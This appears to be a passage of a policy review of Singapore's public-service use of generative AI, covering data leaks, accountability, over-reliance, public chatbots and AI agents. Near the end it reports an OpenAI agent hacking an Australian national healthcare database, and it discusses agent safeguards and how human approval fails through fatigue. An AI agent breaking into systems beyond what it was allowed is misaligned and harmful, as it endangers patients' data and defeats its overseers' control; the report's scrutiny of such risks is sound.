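### Leaks of confidential data

When an officer pastes text into a public chatbot, the text goes to a company's servers, and the company may keep it or train later models on it. In *Preventing disclosure of confidential data through ChatGPT*, the opposition MP Gerald Giam cites the case of Samsung, which banned such tools after its engineers reportedly put internal source code into ChatGPT. He also cites a June 2023 report by LayerX Security, which found that 6 per cent of employees had pasted sensitive data into generative AI tools.

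The government's first safeguard was its confidentiality agreement with Azure OpenAI. Puthucheary added in February 2023 that only civil servants would write work containing highly confidential or sensitive information. The May guidelines reminded officers not to enter sensitive information into tools like ChatGPT.

Josephine Teo gave a fuller answer on 9 January 2024, in reply to Giam and Tan Wu Meng. In *Regulations on Input Prompts for Large Language Models*, Teo (2024) explained that the rules depend on how sensitive the data is. The government keeps highly sensitive applications and data off the internet. For sensitive data, agencies may download and adapt open-source models but must run them on government computers. For less sensitive data, they may use companies' proprietary models under contracts that prohibit retaining the data and limit its use for training. Teo also listed software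 that screens for sensitive data, visual reminders for users and "governance measures to enforce compliance".

Giam had asked which companies had signed non-disclosure agreements and how the government monitored them. Teo described the contracts but, as Giam pointed out, didn't name the companies. Puthucheary had named Azure OpenAI a year earlier. It is also unclear whether Teo's compliance measures were aimed at officers or suppliers. This matters because a customer can't ordinarily check whether a supplier has deleted a prompt. The government would need either a right to audit the supplier or a technical arrangement in which the supplier never stores the text.

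In July 2026 another MP, Fadli Fawzi, asked what had changed. MDDI (2026) replied that the approach of January 2024 still applied and that the government regularly reviewed its rules. Matching the protection to the sensitivity of the data is sensible, and better models are no obvious reason to stop. But the tools around the models have changed too. Now that OGP has connected Pair to agencies' SharePoint files, the software may send a model passages that no officer chose to paste in. A visual reminder does little to prevent this, so more depends on the automatic screening and on who has permission to open which files.

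### Who answers for a flawed document?

Ong and Allen's main criticism was about responsibility. They wrote that legal accountability depends on examining an individual's state of mind. That is already difficult in a large organisation, where many people contribute to one decision, and they argued that adding AI makes it harder. In their view, holding officers responsible for their own use of ChatGPT might clear up some questions, but it would not be enough once the public service built such tools systematically into its work.

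Suppose one officer writes the instructions for a custom assistant, a second uploads a leave policy, and a third pastes the assistant's answer into an email. If the policy is out of date, the third officer may have no way of discovering the mistake, and the second, who could have prevented it, never sees the email. Other people chose the search software, and a company trained the model. Under the 2023 guidelines the third officer is responsible for the email, but blaming that officer may do little to prevent the next mistake.

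Ong and Allen wanted guidance tailored to each use. They would ask whether an officer is using the tool to generate ideas or to look up facts, whether the officer is qualified to check the output, and what effect it might have on the public.

The government replied on 15 July 2023 in a letter published by MDDI. It was written by Weng Wanyi, director of the National AI Office at SNDGO, where Chan also worked. Weng wrote that Ong and Allen had spotted both the problems and the potential. Weng said the government had set rules for cyber and data security and had made it clear that every officer remained responsible for their own work. Weng disclosed that Pair had helped improve the letter and added, "But we are fully accountable and responsible for it."

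This is a good answer for a single document. A named official signed a short text, could check every line and accepted responsibility for it. Managers already treat letters drafted by junior colleagues the same way, and without such a rule officers could blame the software. But Ong and Allen had already conceded that individual responsibility was useful. They were worried about faults in shared instructions, documents or software, and Weng did not explain who answers for those. Still, ChatGPT was only about seven months old, and Ong and Allen had asked for deeper reflection "in due course".

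Three years later, in August 2026, MDDI (2026) told the MP Saktiandi Supaat that agencies must put appropriate safeguards and human oversight in place for the AI they deploy. Agencies also assess the risks themselves, within government-wide requirements for procurement, governance and security. Both the agency and the officer therefore now have duties, but the reply does not cover how they would share the blame for a particular error.

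Saktiandi had also asked how many agencies had deployed generative AI. MDDI gave no number, saying that a simple count of systems would not be a meaningful measure of progress. That's a reasonable point about progress, but a central list would help officials manage risk, because they can't review a system they don't know about.

### Officers who stop checking

Most of these safeguards assume that officers check the drafts. People tend to check less as a tool proves reliable, so officers may miss a larger share of a better model's errors, even though it makes fewer of them.

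Officials have dealt with over-reliance mainly through training. In 2023 Puthucheary said the name "Pair" was meant to suggest a tool that assists a writer without automating the whole process. In October 2025 the government launched a compulsory AI literacy course for all public officers, which according to MDDI covers AI's limitations and responsible use. Most officers had already tried Pair by then, so many had probably already formed their habits.

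A course can teach officers that models can produce false information, but it can't show whether they check their drafts when they are busy. An agency could measure this by planting errors in a sample of drafts and counting how many its officers catch. No such figure appears in any of these replies to Parliament.

### Errors that reach the public

A resident who asks a government chatbot about a grant is more at risk from a wrong answer than an officer using Pair, because the resident may not know the rules, has good reason to trust a government website, and may act on the answer straight away. Officials acknowledged this early. In a written reply of 9 May 2023, *Leverage new AI technologies in Government services*, Teo (2023) said that language models could give people better customised answers, but that the government first had to ensure accuracy and reliability, which she expected to take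 a period of experimentation and testing. Weng's promise to be "extra careful" followed in July.

Fact-checking does not address every concern, because people expect a human to write some messages. Ong and Allen recalled the backlash against a condolence message, partly written by ChatGPT, that was sent after a shooting at an American university.

Vica, the chatbot platform that in July 2023 gave only answers an agency had approved, now combines older language processing with generative AI, according to GovTech's *Virtual Intelligent Chat Assistant (VICA)*. More than 60 agencies run over 100 chatbots on it, about four-fifths of them for the public, and together they receive over 800,000 queries a month. At that volume, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean about 8,000 wrong answers a month. A Singapore Civil Defence Force representative said in GovInsider's *Is it time to say goodbye to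 ‘Ask Jamie’?* that the upgrade had made its chatbot's answers more accurate, but gave no error rate in that comment.

The MP Valerie Lee asked what safeguards applied to AI tools that help officers write to residents. In its May 2026 reply, MDDI (2026) said that AI tools undergo safety and accuracy testing, and must meet data security requirements, before officers can use them. Officers remain responsible for their replies and may not enter sensitive or classified information into unapproved AI systems. This goes further than the 2023 replies, which left most of the checking to the officer. The ministry gave no pass mark or test results, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests are.

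In August 2026, the government was testing a public chatbot for official information in beta, an early version open to users. GovTech and the Public Service Division stressed that it would not replace helplines or officers, as reported in CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). The chatbot appears to be Chat.Gov.SG, which GovTech and MDDI developed with OpenAI and ServiceSG, the government's citizen service arm.

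No officer reads Chat.Gov.SG's answers before residents do, so the government limits what the chatbot is for. According to SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)*, it summarises official websites and does not assess eligibility, make decisions or submit applications. A false answer therefore cannot by itself cause anyone to be refused a payment, though it could still persuade someone not to apply. SupportGoWhere also asks people not to share personal or sensitive information in the chat.

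The limits are also harder to keep to than they look. The Public Service Division's *Transforming how we work as One Public Service* describes a service that makes recommendations based on people's needs and circumstances. Recommending a scheme to someone comes close to telling them they qualify for it, even if the notice refers them to the agency for confirmation.

### Software that acts

A wrong draft does no harm until somebody uses it, but an AI agent can send an email or change a record itself, so its mistake may take effect before anyone has seen it. The agent's next steps may also build on the mistake. If an agent enters the wrong address in a database, for example, other systems may send confidential letters there. MDDI (2025) warned Parliament in November 2025 of such "cascading consequences" and promised a careful approach.

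An agent therefore needs limits on what it can do, and a person has to approve the serious steps before it takes them, because telling officers to check the output is not enough. Singapore's January 2026 guidance for organisations includes both safeguards, along with testing agents and restricting them to approved services, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Answering the opposition MP Sylvia Lim that May, MDDI (2026) wrote that organisations should require human review before high-stakes or irreversible actions and tell users when they are dealing with an agent.

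Human approval can also fail as a safeguard. An officer who must approve an agent's actions a hundred times a day may start approving them without reading the requests, which is another case of the same over-reliance. If approval is required only rarely, more of the agent's actions go unreviewed. Choosing which steps need approval requires knowing which mistakes agents make, but Teo said in July 2026 that the errors and risks are "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*).

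Some safeguards can prevent certain kinds of damage even if the model makes a bad decision and nobody is watching. When GovTech announced its registry of agents in June 2026, its chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, described rules that could stop an agent from deleting files or emailing people outside the government, or limit the number of people it emails. The Star reported that these protections would stay in place if GovTech replaced the underlying commercial AI tool.

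The registry records who owns each agent and what the agent does. That partly answers Ong and Allen's criticism, because an agency would already know which officer was responsible if something went wrong. But the owner might still be unable to explain why the agent acted as it did. As announced, the registry is for agents, so it may not cover the thousands of custom chatbots that only answer questions.

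In October 2026, MPs asked how well Singapore's systems could withstand AI agents, after an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database. Elysia Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, called the hack the first known case of AI hacking a government network. Teo answered that no Singapore agency had received a report of an unsupervised agent being involved in a cyberattack on its systems. Her answer was about attacks, but an agency's own agent could also cause damage by mistake.

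On 7 October, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told Parliament about the agencies' trials of agents. He said existing rules on risk management, human accountability and incident reporting already applied to agents. The government was reviewing how to strengthen those rules. The most useful results from such trials would be how often an agent tried to do something wrong, how often an officer or an automatic rule stopped it, and how long it took to undo the actions that weren't stopped.

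A month later, Singapore authorities warned people not to give personal AI agents the broad access and implicit trust they would give a human assistant, according to CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* (2026). GovTech was still developing its own registry on 4 November, when Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, answered an MP's proposal for a national one. Lau left the possibility open but said the government would first work with industry and build on emerging standards, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).
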